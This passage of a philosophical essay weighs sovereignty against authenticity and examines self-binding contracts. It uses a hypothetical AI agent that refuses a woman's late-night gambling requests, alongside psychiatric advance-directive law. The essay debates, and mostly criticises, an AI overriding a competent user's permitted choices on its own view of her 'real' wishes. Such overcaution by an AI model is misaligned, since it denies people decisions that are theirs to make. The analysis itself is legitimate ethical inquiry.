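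He compares two cancer patients, Jill and Jack. Both choose chemotherapy, which could give them up to two years to live, over palliative care, which would give them about six months. Jill understands her situation. Jack has a cognitive impairment and doesn't understand the difference in time or how much the treatment would make him suffer. Jill's decision seems to settle which treatment she should get in a way that Jack's does not.

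Authenticity alone cannot explain why, because people without capacity can have deep commitments, as an unconscious Christian Scientist does. Sovereignty alone cannot explain it either. Schwan imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia and cannot follow the most basic details of a medical procedure. She refuses dialysis because, she says, "I'd like my blood to stay in my body". It still seems to be her decision whether her blood stays in her body, and her refusal counts against treating her, even if her doctors ought to treat her in the end.

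Schwan answers that when a patient has capacity, respecting her sovereignty and respecting her authenticity are likely to require the same thing. Someone who understands her options and can reason about them will probably choose what fits her commitments, so doctors who follow Jill's decision probably serve both. They lack that assurance with Jack. Capacity is therefore evidence about the reasons for following a decision, but is not itself one of those reasons.

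Decision-making capacity is therefore a poor test of whose choices to respect. Schwan cites an analysis by Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), which found that 2.8% of healthy elderly adults and 68% of patients with learning disabilities lacked capacity, and he doubts that all of these people are unable to decide autonomously. He then supposes that Jack, who lacks capacity, and Jill, who has it, both choose chemotherapy, and that we know it conflicts with their deep commitments. As long as Jack can still govern himself, their cases are now the same with respect to autonomy. Sovereignty favours giving each of them the chemotherapy, and authenticity favours withholding it. Jill's capacity doesn't separate the cases, because it made it likely that her choice fitted her commitments, and we already know that it does not.

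So the reply on the woman's behalf was too quick. Her capacity suggests that the bet fits what she cares about, but she has told the agent otherwise, more than once. That doesn't establish that the agent may refuse her. Schwan says he is unsure how to weigh sovereignty against authenticity when they conflict, and asks only that people do it consistently. He also admits that his two suppositions about Jill are odd, since we are seldom if ever certain of another person's commitments. Clinicians have validated tests for capacity, but he knows of no account of autonomy that comes with one. An agent that overrode a capable person because her choice did not fit her commitments would be relying on a judgment about those commitments, which nobody has a good way to measure.

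### Coercion in the name of a real self

The defender might say that the woman's real self is the one that wants to stop gambling, and that the agent obeys her by refusing. Isaiah Berlin attacked this way of talking in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished negative liberty, which depends on how far others interfere with a person, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. People who value self-mastery may come to think of themselves as divided between a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self of passions, and someone else can then claim to speak for the higher self.

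Berlin draws a logical distinction between coercing a person for her own good and doing what she has chosen. He accepts that coercion may sometimes benefit her, and may even enlarge her liberty. But like Dworkin, he rejects the claim that she has in effect already chosen whatever she would choose if she were wiser, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation". In a 1962 television interview with Bamber Gascoigne, he allowed that there can be adequate reasons for limiting people's freedom, but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

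The logical point does not apply equally to every version of the betting case. Berlin was thinking of a hidden self that the actual person may know little or nothing about. In version three, the agent has only inferred the woman's wish from her deposits and searches, so it is relying on something uncomfortably close to such a self. In version one, she has the wish and has said so, so the defender can fairly deny having invented it. But she has not chosen to have the agent refuse her. An agent that told her she had would be impersonating her in Berlin's sense, even though it was right about what she wants to want.

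He argues that the idea of positive liberty has historically been easier to abuse in this way than that of negative liberty. He admits that the same trick works with negative liberty, if someone says that the self others must leave alone is the "real" one and not the person with her actual wishes. So he is not claiming that self-mastery leads logically to tyranny, and a defender of higher-order desires can accept his history. That history still gives reason to be wary of anyone who has both the power to coerce people and the job of saying what their real selves want. The concern is greater with governments that have power over whole populations than with one agent and a tennis bet, although the agent does have both roles.

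### Feinberg and Groll on who decides

Appeals to sovereignty need some account of what belongs to a person's domain. Joel Feinberg's list, which Schwan quotes, includes her body, her privacy, her land and other property, and "at least the vital life-decisions". Schwan notices that the list contains only areas of life and doesn't mention the abilities of the person in charge of them. The woman's money is her property, so by Feinberg's list the bet falls within her domain even though she is ashamed of wanting it.

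Grill reads Feinberg as relying heavily on our sense that our choices are ours to make. On this view, other people are not entitled to accept or reject our choices according to their own judgment, even their judgment of what we prefer. That would rule out the agent's refusal in version one, which rests on such a judgment. Feinberg makes an exception for substantially nonvoluntary choices, which he treats as if someone else had made them. Grill finds this exaggerated, because people identify with even these choices and take some responsibility for them. He thinks Feinberg could protect only a narrow class of choices because he wanted respect for them to override well-being every time. If respect for choice can sometimes be outweighed, it can extend to every choice a person makes.

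In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll objects to weighing a person's will against other considerations when the question is her own good. He distinguishes treating her will as "substantively decisive" from treating it as "structurally decisive". Her will is substantively decisive when it is one consideration among others and happens to outweigh them. It is structurally decisive when her decision settles the matter without being weighed against the other considerations.

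Fatima, a character in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), can illustrate the difference. She loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Tonight the band Napalm Death is in town. A friend who has her keys might weigh her hearing, her pleasure and the strength of her wish to go, and decide that her wish narrowly outweighs the risk. He would then return the keys because she wants to go, but he would still have treated the decision as his, and he would have kept them if her doctors' forecast had been slightly worse. If he had treated her will as structurally decisive, he would have returned the keys because they are hers and she had decided to go, though he might also have offered her earplugs.

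An agent that weighed the woman's request against her higher-order desire every night would be like Fatima's friend. It might place nine bets out of ten, but it would place each one only because her request happened to outweigh her higher-order desire. Grill would find this acceptable in principle, since he understands respect as giving weight to choices and preferences. Groll would say the agent misunderstands what it is to respect a competent adult's will, even on the nights when it does what she asks. Groll's view better explains why Hugo could complain about a colleague who brought him the hoagie he ordered, but only after deliberating over whether to honour the order.

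### When the defender can still justify a refusal

Enoch leaves open the possibility that authenticity is the fundamental value, and that sovereignty matters only because people who have the last word usually live more in line with their commitments. This would help the defender a great deal, because sovereignty might then count for nothing when the two conflict, as in the woman's case. But it would then be hard to explain what is wrong with keeping the salt from Enoch or swapping one hummus wrap for another, where no deep commitment is involved. And even if sovereignty is valuable only for what it usually brings, a person does not really have it if she gets the last word only when others think she is being true to herself.

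A more modest reply is that sovereignty can be outweighed. Schwan says so explicitly, and Enoch allows that a doctor may perhaps transfuse the frightened patient over his refusal, because his life depends on it. This reply applies when the harm would be grave and hard to undo and asking or warning the person has failed. If the woman told the agent at half past eleven to stake all the money she had saved for a house, the agent might be justified in refusing until morning.

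The refusal would still take a decision from her, and its justification would rest mainly on the size of the loss. A contented gambler who gave the same instruction would also stand to lose a house. But the woman's higher-order desire weakens the case against refusing her. Refusing the contented gambler goes against both his sovereignty and his authenticity, whereas refusing her goes against her sovereignty but is supported by her authenticity. There may therefore be a middling range of stakes at which the agent could justifiably refuse her but not him. An agent that refused her on this ground should admit that it was overruling her. The reply does not apply to Hugo's sandwich or an ordinary small bet, and Feinberg would not accept it for any voluntary choice.

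The defender's other reply concerns compulsion. For Schwan, forming an intention or making up one's mind is enough to count as deciding, and people do this even while confused or badly informed. But he grants that if a compulsion unconnected to Dilara's wider beliefs and commitments drove her to refuse dialysis, her refusal might not be autonomous. The present demand would then barely count as a decision, and overriding it would infringe her sovereignty little, if at all. The agent could then go by authenticity, much as the doctor does when the man who fears needles has fainted.

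This justification covers Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and might cover the woman on a night when she has lost control, has repeatedly tried to put the phone down and keeps asking for one more bet. It does not cover ordinary weakness of will. Weakness and compulsion can involve the same conflict of desires, so the agent would need other evidence that she had lost control. The justification would also last only as long as the compulsion did. Unlike an unconscious patient, the woman can speak for herself in the morning, when the agent could ask whether she would like it to refuse her next time.

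## How an earlier instruction could bind a later refusal

In version two of the betting case, the agent asks the woman in the morning whether she would like it to refuse her next time. She says yes and tells it to refuse any bet after ten at night from now on, whatever she says later. Unlike in version one, she has exercised the power that Enoch calls consent, so the agent can say that it is carrying out her decision.

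Her earlier order is a stronger reason to override her later refusal than a higher-order desire is, because it concerns her sovereignty as well as her authenticity. It would concern her sovereignty even if she were content to like gambling.

But at half past eleven the woman tells the agent to ignore the order, and someone who can give permission can normally withdraw it. A patient who signs a consent form on Monday can call off the operation on Tuesday, and the surgeon must then not operate, even though the patient meant it when she signed. The woman tried to prevent this by adding "whatever I say later", but those words are part of the order, so if she can withdraw the order she can withdraw them too.

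In *Binding Future Selves*, Matsumura (2014) questions why a person's later choice should count for more than an earlier one, and criticizes American courts that have declined to hold people to certain intimate agreements. In one case, a husband had signed forms giving the couple's frozen embryos to his wife if they separated, but he objected when she later asked for them. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not have enforced one that made him a parent against his will. Matsumura replies that both of the husband's choices concerned parenthood, and that the courts have not explained why the later one is closer to who he is. A later choice is not truer just because it is later, though the person making it may know more about how things turned out. The wife also had her own stake in the agreement, whereas the agent loses nothing if the woman bets.

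### Rival selves

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) asks how outsiders should choose between the person who gave an order like this and the person who countermands it. People ordinarily plan to satisfy their later preferences. Someone who expects to want to watch the late film books a hotel room with a television. But he might ask for a room without one because he expects to want the film and, Schelling says, would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He behaves as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what happens during the other's turn. Schelling asks whether a friend who has promised one self to frustrate the other must keep that promise, and whether it is even permissible to keep it.

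Many cases look easy. Schelling begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Three seamen hold Ahab down while he begs them not to let it happen. He understands the danger of leaving the wound untreated and speaks clearly, but nobody doubts that the men are right to hold him.

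Schelling becomes less sure of this example. If he were Ahab he would thank the men afterwards, but he sees that his thanks would not prove they had done right. He also distrusts his confidence that he would want the iron, since nobody is about to burn him. If the other leg were infected too, he might withdraw his thanks for fear that they would do it again. He concludes that he has no way to decide whether an hour of extreme pain is more than a life is worth, so he is taking sides when he supports the Ahab who wants to live.

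People who design agents, or write about them, are likely to take sides in the same way. They mostly work when they are calm and have no bet to place, so the woman who gave the order seems more like them than the woman who wants to bet. Schelling notices a similar bias in himself. He writes only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

The agent also cannot simply side with whichever self spoke first. Schelling worries that the wrong self might "get the jump". Late one night, the woman might give an advance order telling the agent to place every bet she asks for over the next week and to ignore anything she says at breakfast. Schelling reports Jon Elster's suggestion that typically only one self plans ahead to constrain the other, and that this can help identify the authentic self. This doesn't help when both selves plan ahead.

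Describing the woman as two rival selves also makes it harder to treat her order as consent. If the woman in the morning and the woman at night were two people, the first would be telling the agent to restrain the second, and she could not consent on the second's behalf. The order is consent only if she is one person restricting herself, and in that case the person who objects at night is the same person who gave the order.

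### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) takes the idea of successive selves further. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits connect one part of her life to another, and these connections can be strong or weak. Parfit compares this to how we sometimes treat Anglo-Saxon and medieval England as successive nations. Someone who has changed greatly might likewise speak of an earlier self.

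Parfit's example is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from a promise she made to that young man.

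Parfit contrasts this with a promise never to give a smoker cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The smoker cannot release you simply by begging, because addiction clouds his judgment. Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast as the same kind of case. Most of us believe that a person whose judgment is clear can always release people from their promises to him, whatever the promises say. The Russian's judgment is clear, so his wife is still bound only if he is no longer the person she promised. He could not release her then, just as nobody can release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

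In *Parfit and the Russians*, a reply to a later version of the case, Beck (1989) accepts these rules about promises and uses them to argue against Parfit. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one had no right to give away his land, because one self cannot bind another. The wife has probably changed over the years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. If the husband has only partly changed, he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck even suggests that if losing his ideals is like dying, she has become his widow, and the document no longer gives her a say.

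His point about the land is a problem for any advance order that relies on successive selves. If the earlier self is so different from the later one that the later one cannot cancel her instructions, she is also too different to give instructions about the later one's property. If they are the same person, she can give the order, but it seems she can also cancel it. The gambling woman is clearly the same person when she gives the order and when she bets, perhaps fifteen hours later, with the same memories and character.

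### Promises to oneself

If she is one person, her order looks like a promise to herself. Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so she can release herself whenever she likes, and the promise doesn't seem to bind her. If she cannot release herself, her earlier self controls her later self. Philosophers call this the paradox of self-release, and *Paradoxical Obligations* (de Leeuw 2025) discusses it together with the question of whether people have duties to themselves. Schelling finds the same puzzle in the law, where a man who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he chooses to smoke.

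Bringing in a second person does not solve the problem. Ulysses' crew promised him that they would keep him tied up, so he is entitled to release them from that promise. As Schelling points out, an army recruit cannot end his contract by changing his mind, because the army has its own interest in keeping him. The agent has no such interest in the woman's bets. If someone gave it one, say by paying its maker for every bet it refused, it would be harder to believe that it was refusing for her sake.

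A better answer is to treat the woman's instruction as suspending a right, rather than as a promise. People can give up some rights for good. If she gives her brother her bicycle, she cannot get it back by changing her mind. Perhaps she can also give up a right for a while. On this reading, she permits the agent to refuse her and gives up the power to withdraw that permission between ten at night and the morning, though she can still withdraw it at noon. Schelling imagines contracts of this kind. In one, an instructor is both allowed and required to push a frightened parachute student out of the plane. In another, a man asks to be kept in a cell until he has gone thirty days without smoking. If he screams to get out, someone has to find out why, but they can leave him there if he only wants a cigarette.

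The paradox does not rule out a suspension like this, but John Stuart Mill's example of a man who asks to become a slave shows that there must be limits on it. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) defends such contracts but agrees with Mill that respect for a person's autonomy is a poor reason for taking it away permanently. Even if the suspension lasts only until morning, holding her to it after she objects needs some justification.

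### When the later decision is less competent

The simplest justification would be that she has lost decision-making capacity, so her objection lacks the authority to cancel the order. People lose capacity in many of the crises for which they write self-binding directives, and Standing and Lawlor set such cases aside as much less controversial.

They write about people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or addiction who are "spiralling", a stage between remission and relapse. One example, taken from Ryan Spellecy, is Lucy, a successful microbiology professor with schizophrenia. After a long time without a relapse, she decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and eventually disappears and lives on the streets until the police bring her to a hospital. Prompt treatment during the spiral might prevent the relapse, but many people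 at that stage still pass a legal test of competence.

The woman who wants to bet on the tennis would easily pass a capacity test, and Ulysses might pass one too. Standing and Lawlor imagine him explaining at the mast that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, that this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and that he cannot think of a better death.

They reply that competence comes in degrees. People become more competent at the guitar with practice, and a threshold of competence has to be a point on some scale. So a patient may be competent both when she signs the contract and when she refuses treatment, but less competent the second time. Doctors could compare the two levels directly, or they could keep a threshold and set it higher than usual for someone who wants to overturn a contract she wrote carefully after earlier relapses.

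Comparing levels of competence directly would override too many choices. Most people think better when they are rested, so a decision made on Sunday morning would regularly outrank one made on Friday night. The comparison could also favour the later refusal, because if the woman gave her order in a panic after a heavy loss, she may be thinking more clearly now. Setting a higher threshold of competence for the refusal is more plausible, since the threshold can already depend on how difficult and serious a decision is. But the contract justifies raising the threshold only if it already has some authority over the later refusal, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

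Besides competence, Standing and Lawlor appeal to authenticity, arguing that a contract protects the patient's most meaningful concerns. They add that a doctor who ignores it may be neglecting a vulnerable patient who was relying on him. They also argue that enforcement can be soft paternalism, because doctors may be unable to tell whether a patient is spiralling or has really changed her mind, much as the bystander cannot tell whether the man at the bridge knows about the damage. Doctors can treat her until she is stable, and then she is free to cancel the contract.

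The comparison with the bridge is limited. Unlike the bystander, the doctors would keep holding a patient who could explain the danger perfectly well, and their drugs may change the state of mind they are waiting to consult. A delay can also amount to a refusal. A patient who still objects to her medication next month can stop taking it then, but someone made to wait until morning will have missed the tennis match.

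*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* rejects the idea that a contract can justify compulsion when the patient still has capacity. It concerns people who ask hospitals to admit them under compulsion because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. One argument for compelling them is that their impulses come from brain processes they cannot control. The paper replies that if this removed their free will, it would remove healthy people's too, and the same argument could then be used to justify compulsory care for healthy people.

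Another argument is that a patient who asks for compulsion is paternalistic only towards herself. But other people have to carry out the compulsion, perhaps using physical restraints and forced medication on someone who now objects and probably still has capacity. The paper holds that, with or without a contract, they may do this only if they have good reason to think that she lacks capacity at the time and that the care will help her.

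The evidence that it will help this group is weak. The paper reports that inpatient care has uncertain or even negative effects on suicide and self-harm, and cites a British guideline warning that taking over responsibility can undermine a person's ability to care for herself. An agent that refuses bets every night might have a similar effect if the woman never learns to put the phone down herself. This is a good reason to hesitate before giving or agreeing to enforce such an order. But the order could still have authority, because a person's sovereignty includes the right to make unwise decisions, and asking for restraint may be one of them.

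### Control over a whole life

Another defence starts from the fact that the woman will have to live with the results of what happens tonight. On this view, others should respect her power to shape her circumstances over time, and neither her past wishes nor her present ones are decisive by themselves. She can arrange a month without gambling if the agent keeps to her earlier order, but not if it always follows her latest instruction, which gives her control only over each separate evening.

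The case of J.S., which Winston and co-authors described in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1982, shows the appeal of letting an earlier instruction bind a later refusal. Others honoured J.S.'s refusal at the time, and J.S. later regretted it. Following J.S.'s most recent decision seems to have led to a result J.S. did not want.

But regret alone does not justify enforcing an earlier order, because it would also give us a reason to override anyone who will be sorry later, including people who never gave an order. People can also regret having been held to an order. Schelling's doubt about Ahab's thanks applies to regret too, since both show only which side the person is on afterwards. Schelling also asks, when discussing requests to die, how many later selves must endorse a decision before "we count a quorum".

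It is also unclear why tonight should not count as part of the woman's life over time. She can shape what happens to her by placing a bet or by dropping a plan she no longer believes in. If she now thinks a few small bets do no harm, an agent that holds her to the order reduces her control over her life. The defence therefore supports enforcing the order only while she still believes in the plan behind it.

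### Settled plans

Spellecy's test for a genuine change of mind is whether the person has rationally reconsidered her plan. Wanting very badly to depart from it is not enough. Standing and Lawlor adopt this test, which draws on Bratman's view that plans resist change in a way that desires do not.

Standing and Lawlor illustrate this with Jack, who has signed a Ulysses contract. In one case, he makes an appointment to cancel it and explains that he no longer accepts the prospect of treatment against his wishes. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and Jack insists to his psychiatrist that he is fine without it. Standing and Lawlor would let him cancel in the first case but would probably enforce the contract in the second. They want the psychiatrist to examine how he reached his decision rather than judge the decision itself. False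 beliefs, faulty reasoning, or desires that are seriously inconsistent with his fundamental plans would count in favour of enforcement.

This proposal is the most promising because it gives Jack a way to cancel and does not assume that his earlier decision was better. But inconsistency with his fundamental plans is an unreliable sign, because someone who has really changed his plans will also want things that are inconsistent with the old ones. Jack would also have to meet a higher standard than we usually set for competent adults, who may change their minds for bad reasons or for none. Hugo, for example, did not have to prove that he had rationally reconsidered his diet before he could order a hoagie.

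A defender can reply that Hugo never asked anyone to hold him to his diet, whereas Jack did ask. This reply works if Jack knew when he signed that he would later have to meet this standard, and if he now objects for the sort of reason he had in mind then. But sometimes the reason is new. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to pay a penalty if anyone sees him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Standing and Lawlor would ask why he had not cancelled the arrangement earlier, but he may have learned of his illness only that afternoon.

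### Learning from experience

New experience can also change someone's mind, and it is harder to assess than a new fact. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss people in trials of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a computer or a robotic arm. Participants may agree at the start that surgeons will remove the implant when the study ends, but some may later depend on it and experience it as part of themselves. One user told interviewers that she had stopped saying she moved the robotic arm and started saying "I moved my arm". Another patient, whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures, described its removal as losing an irreplaceable part of herself.

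Zhao and Lin think the participant's original consent may no longer settle whether to remove the implant, because she could not have known what it would be like to live with the device and then face losing it. They do not say the consent was invalid. They argue that we should not presume she has become less autonomous just because her preferences have changed, though they do not claim she has become more so. If she still has capacity, they think her present preference should ordinarily carry substantial weight. They do not estimate how often participants change in this way, but it is enough for their argument that some might.

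Ahab also learns from experience what the iron feels like, so a person is not always entitled to cancel an earlier decision after learning something they could not have known before. But his plea lasts only as long as his terror and pain, and he shows no sign afterwards of wishing the men had listened. The implant user reached her new view by living with the device, perhaps for years, and she may hold it calmly. She also never asked anyone to ignore a later objection. She agreed to the removal as the planned end of a study, which is ordinary consent rather than a Ulysses contract.

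### A lapse or a change of mind

The authority of the woman's order depends on whether her request tonight is a lapse she foresaw or a change of mind. In a lapse, she still has the plan behind the order but departs from it under the kind of pressure the order was meant to guard against. If she has changed her mind, she has given up the plan or found a reason to revise it.

A person can foresee a request without that request being a lapse. Parfit's Russian foresaw exactly what he would ask his wife to do, but he foresaw it as a change of mind. If she refuses him, she holds him to convictions he no longer has. An order also covers only the lapses it was about, so the woman's order doesn't permit the agent to block a midnight payment for whisky, even if she would regret the whisky just as much in the morning.

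When the request is a lapse that she foresaw, her later instruction does not override the earlier one simply because it is later. When she gave the earlier order, she considered an objection of this kind and decided what the agent should do about it. She had already taken into account everything she has told it tonight. She also keeps final control over the arrangement, because she can cancel it during the day. The agent is still denying her something she wants now, but it has a much better claim to be following her will than it had in version one, when she had made no decision about being refused.

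If she has changed her mind, the agent loses that claim. It would be enforcing a plan that is no longer hers, and doing so for her own good would be paternalism. At most, the old order would justify a short delay while the agent found out whether she had changed her mind. This might be hard to tell, because she could say "I know what I told you, but I've thought about it" in either case, and she might believe it in both.

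## Where the law lets people bind themselves

The woman's agent has to judge whether tonight's request is a lapse or a change of mind. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with psychiatric patients, gamblers and people at risk of suicide, and have mostly handled it through procedure. Their rules settle in advance who may ask for a restriction, who decides that it applies, and how the person can end a restriction she asked for earlier.

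Few places let psychiatric patients bind themselves. Of Germany, the Netherlands and England, only the Netherlands uses self-binding directives (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

### How a Dutch directive works

Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. Until 2020, compulsory care meant care in a psychiatric hospital. The Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care, in force since 1 January 2020, also lets clinicians give it at home, for example as forced medication, according to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*.

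The patient writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. Internetconsultatie.nl, a Dutch public consultation site, has the text of the Act with proposed amendments included. Under this version, the patient must be at least sixteen and able to judge her own interests reasonably in matters of her psychiatric care, and an independent doctor or other approved expert must state in writing whether she can. She and the clinician then describe the circumstances in which she should receive care against her will, the kinds of care clinicians may use, the longest it may last and the circumstances in which it must end. They also set how long the directive is valid and name relatives or friends to contact. She, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign it, and the director sends a copy to the public prosecutor, among others.

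Dutch patients who refuse ordinary medical treatment in advance face far fewer formalities. Nobody has to assess their capacity when they write the document, and the law prescribes no particular content (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*).

The patient helps to write the trigger, so it can fit her illness. A psychologist interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* described a patient whose directive takes effect if she develops manic symptoms or reduces or stops her medication. Clinicians are then to admit her immediately and start a drug named in the directive.

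But a judge must authorize the compulsion, and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case. By contrast, the same betting agent took the woman's order, decides whether it covers tonight's request, and withholds the money.

To revoke or amend the directive, the patient has to meet the same conditions as when she made it. As she intended, this stops her from cancelling it during a crisis just by saying so. But it also makes the directive harder to cancel when she is well. Read literally, the rule requires the clinician and the medical director to sign again, so she may need the cooperation of the people whose power over her she wants to end. If she does nothing, the directive expires at the end of its period of validity.

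Germany has no formal requirements for revoking an advance directive, and a patient's advance refusal of psychiatric treatment binds her doctors even while she is detained in hospital. Gloeckler and colleagues think easy revocation makes sense there, because revoking a refusal only lets doctors treat the patient, while the refusal itself may expose her to great harm. A Dutch patient who revokes a self-binding directive gives up a protection, so a mistaken revocation could do her more harm. But if she has really changed her mind and cannot get the revocation accepted, doctors may treat a competent adult against her will. The people interviewed in Germany for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* saw that doctors could misjudge capacity both when applying a directive and when a patient asks to revoke it after a crisis. They suggested that more than one psychiatrist should assess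 capacity.

### Why so few Dutch patients have one

The Dutch researchers interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and one policy expert between February 2020 and October 2021. These interviews are the first evidence from people with experience of court-enforceable directives. The researchers had difficulty recruiting even seven patients, because very few people in the Netherlands have completed a directive and clinicians rarely use one to provide compulsory care.

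Those who had directives mostly valued them. One patient said she never becomes dangerous enough to meet the usual legal test for compulsory admission, so without the directive nobody could admit her early. Another said that an assessment for compulsory care strips her of everything, and that deciding some things beforehand, such as which hospital to avoid, leaves her a little autonomy. The policy expert had seen directives work without any compulsion, because having one gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment as outpatients.

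In practice, it was sometimes hard to tell when the trigger had been met. One patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and she admitted that it is hard to say when excitement becomes hypomania, a milder form of mania. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to warn that the patient was doing badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Unlike the staff, she had seen earlier episodes begin. A directive can name relatives to contact, but it does not oblige clinicians to believe them.

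Several things kept the number of directives low. Some professionals had never heard of them, and one patient was shocked that her clinicians treated the directive as new when the law had allowed it for years. Psychiatrists told another patient that drafting one was a lot of work and didn't always succeed. Patients also have to want to plan for their illness and understand it well enough to do so. The 2020 law complicated matters by creating other documents for recording a patient's wishes, such as a non-binding "care card", and interviewees feared that busy clinicians would not see what a self-binding directive adds.

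The courts were also slow: a patient can deteriorate within a couple of days, and authorization takes much longer. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to begin at once. Authorization should have been possible within three days, but it did not come in time. When authorization is late, clinicians have to use the ordinary routes to compulsion, which Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* lists as an authorization from a judge or a crisis measure from the mayor. Ordinary compulsory care is allowed only when nothing else can eliminate serious harm, and many patients write a directive to get help before that point.

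Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012), in *Choosing to limit choice*, had already warned that too many detailed rules would threaten the empowerment the Dutch provisions were meant to bring patients. Each rule probably protects someone. One psychologist, for example, described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one, and thought the partner and the professionals should each check the other's influence over what the patient wrote. But a careful procedure does little for a patient if it finishes after her crisis is over.

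The Dutch researchers would shorten the procedure but keep the judge. The patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts would apply together, and a judge would hear her and decide within 24 hours. Under the amendments on Internetconsultatie.nl, the clinician could begin temporary compulsory care once the prosecutor had applied to the court, and continue it until the judge ruled. But the draft also requires that the patient meet the general criteria for compulsory care, which include serious harm resulting from her disorder. If parliament enacted it in that form, a directive would bring treatment sooner after the harm threshold was crossed, but apparently not before. A patient who never reached that threshold would not get the early treatment that was her main reason for making the directive.

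A faster court would probably not be enough, because directives without a binding clause have most of the same problems. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (Schwarz, Meier-Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 41 studies of patients' views on psychiatric advance directives. Patients had difficulty completing a directive in 30 of the studies, and professionals did not follow directives in 25. The people treating a patient in a crisis often do not know that a directive exists. One of the Dutch patients had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team did not tell the ward about it until a week after she arrived.

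### A capable refusal in England and Wales

English law gives an earlier instruction much less power over a later refusal. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance but cannot demand one, and the refusal does not apply if she has capacity when the time comes to decide. Bielby (2014), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, quotes a 2003 judgment that a condition meant to make an advance directive irrevocable is "contrary to public policy and void". He infers that English courts would treat an arrangement as unlawful if it let a patient's earlier instruction override her competent change of mind.

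Lucy, the professor whose relapse Standing and Lawlor hoped to prevent, could therefore not bind herself in England for the period when she is becoming ill but still has capacity. Bielby would like the law to allow such arrangements. He suggests that a patient might share her legal power to decide with someone she trusts, who would help her make the arrangement and carry it out. He also sees a possible difference between an instruction that nobody can revoke, which the 2003 judgment forbids, and one that makes a later choice harder but can still be revoked.

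On his account, American law also lets a person with capacity revoke her directive at any time. Arizona and Washington State let her decide, when she makes the directive, whether she will be able to withdraw it after losing capacity. She can therefore bind herself, but only for times when she lacks capacity, which most writers on the subject consider the easy cases.

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which reformed the law on compulsory psychiatric care, introduces the "advance choice document" in section 44. This is a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment. They must have capacity when they write it, and it covers only times when they lack capacity. In England, the health service must make whatever arrangements it considers appropriate to tell people about these documents and help them write one. It must also consider the particular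 benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital. Local health boards in Wales have similar duties.

Section 44 does not make the document a self-binding directive. A patient can use it to ask for early admission, but the section does not oblige anyone to admit her. Section 11 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* requires the clinician in charge of treatment to consider the patient's past and present wishes, including anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity. If she lacks capacity, the clinician must also consider what she would want if she had it. The section does not require the clinician to carry out these wishes.

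A valid advance decision to refuse treatment has more force but is not absolute. Under section 13, clinicians need a compelling reason and a certificate from a second doctor to give a detained patient medication that conflicts with such a decision, except in some urgent cases. They have a compelling reason if no appropriate alternative is available, or if the patient has ruled out every alternative too.

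Section 13 applies the same test to a detained patient who has capacity and does not consent. A patient with capacity in England can therefore override her own earlier request for treatment, but not always her doctors' decision to treat her. For someone with a severe recurring illness, the realistic alternative to a self-binding directive may be compulsion on terms she had no part in setting. This matters to the argument about respect because opponents of these directives often compare a patient who has bound herself with one who is free to refuse.

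These provisions will take time to reach patients. Section 44 did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent, and Camden Council does not expect substantial changes before 2027, according to its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*. One London mental health trust began offering advance choice documents early and hired senior professionals to help patients write them. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports 77 completed documents so far. Staff said large caseloads got in the way, and patients doubted that anyone would find or honour their documents in a crisis.

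Namasaba and colleagues also cite systematic reviews in which such documents reduced detentions by up to 25%. If documents that do not bind the patient can do that, some of the benefit people credit to self-binding may come from planning for a crisis with a clinician rather than from the power to overrule a refusal.

### What people with bipolar disorder said about binding

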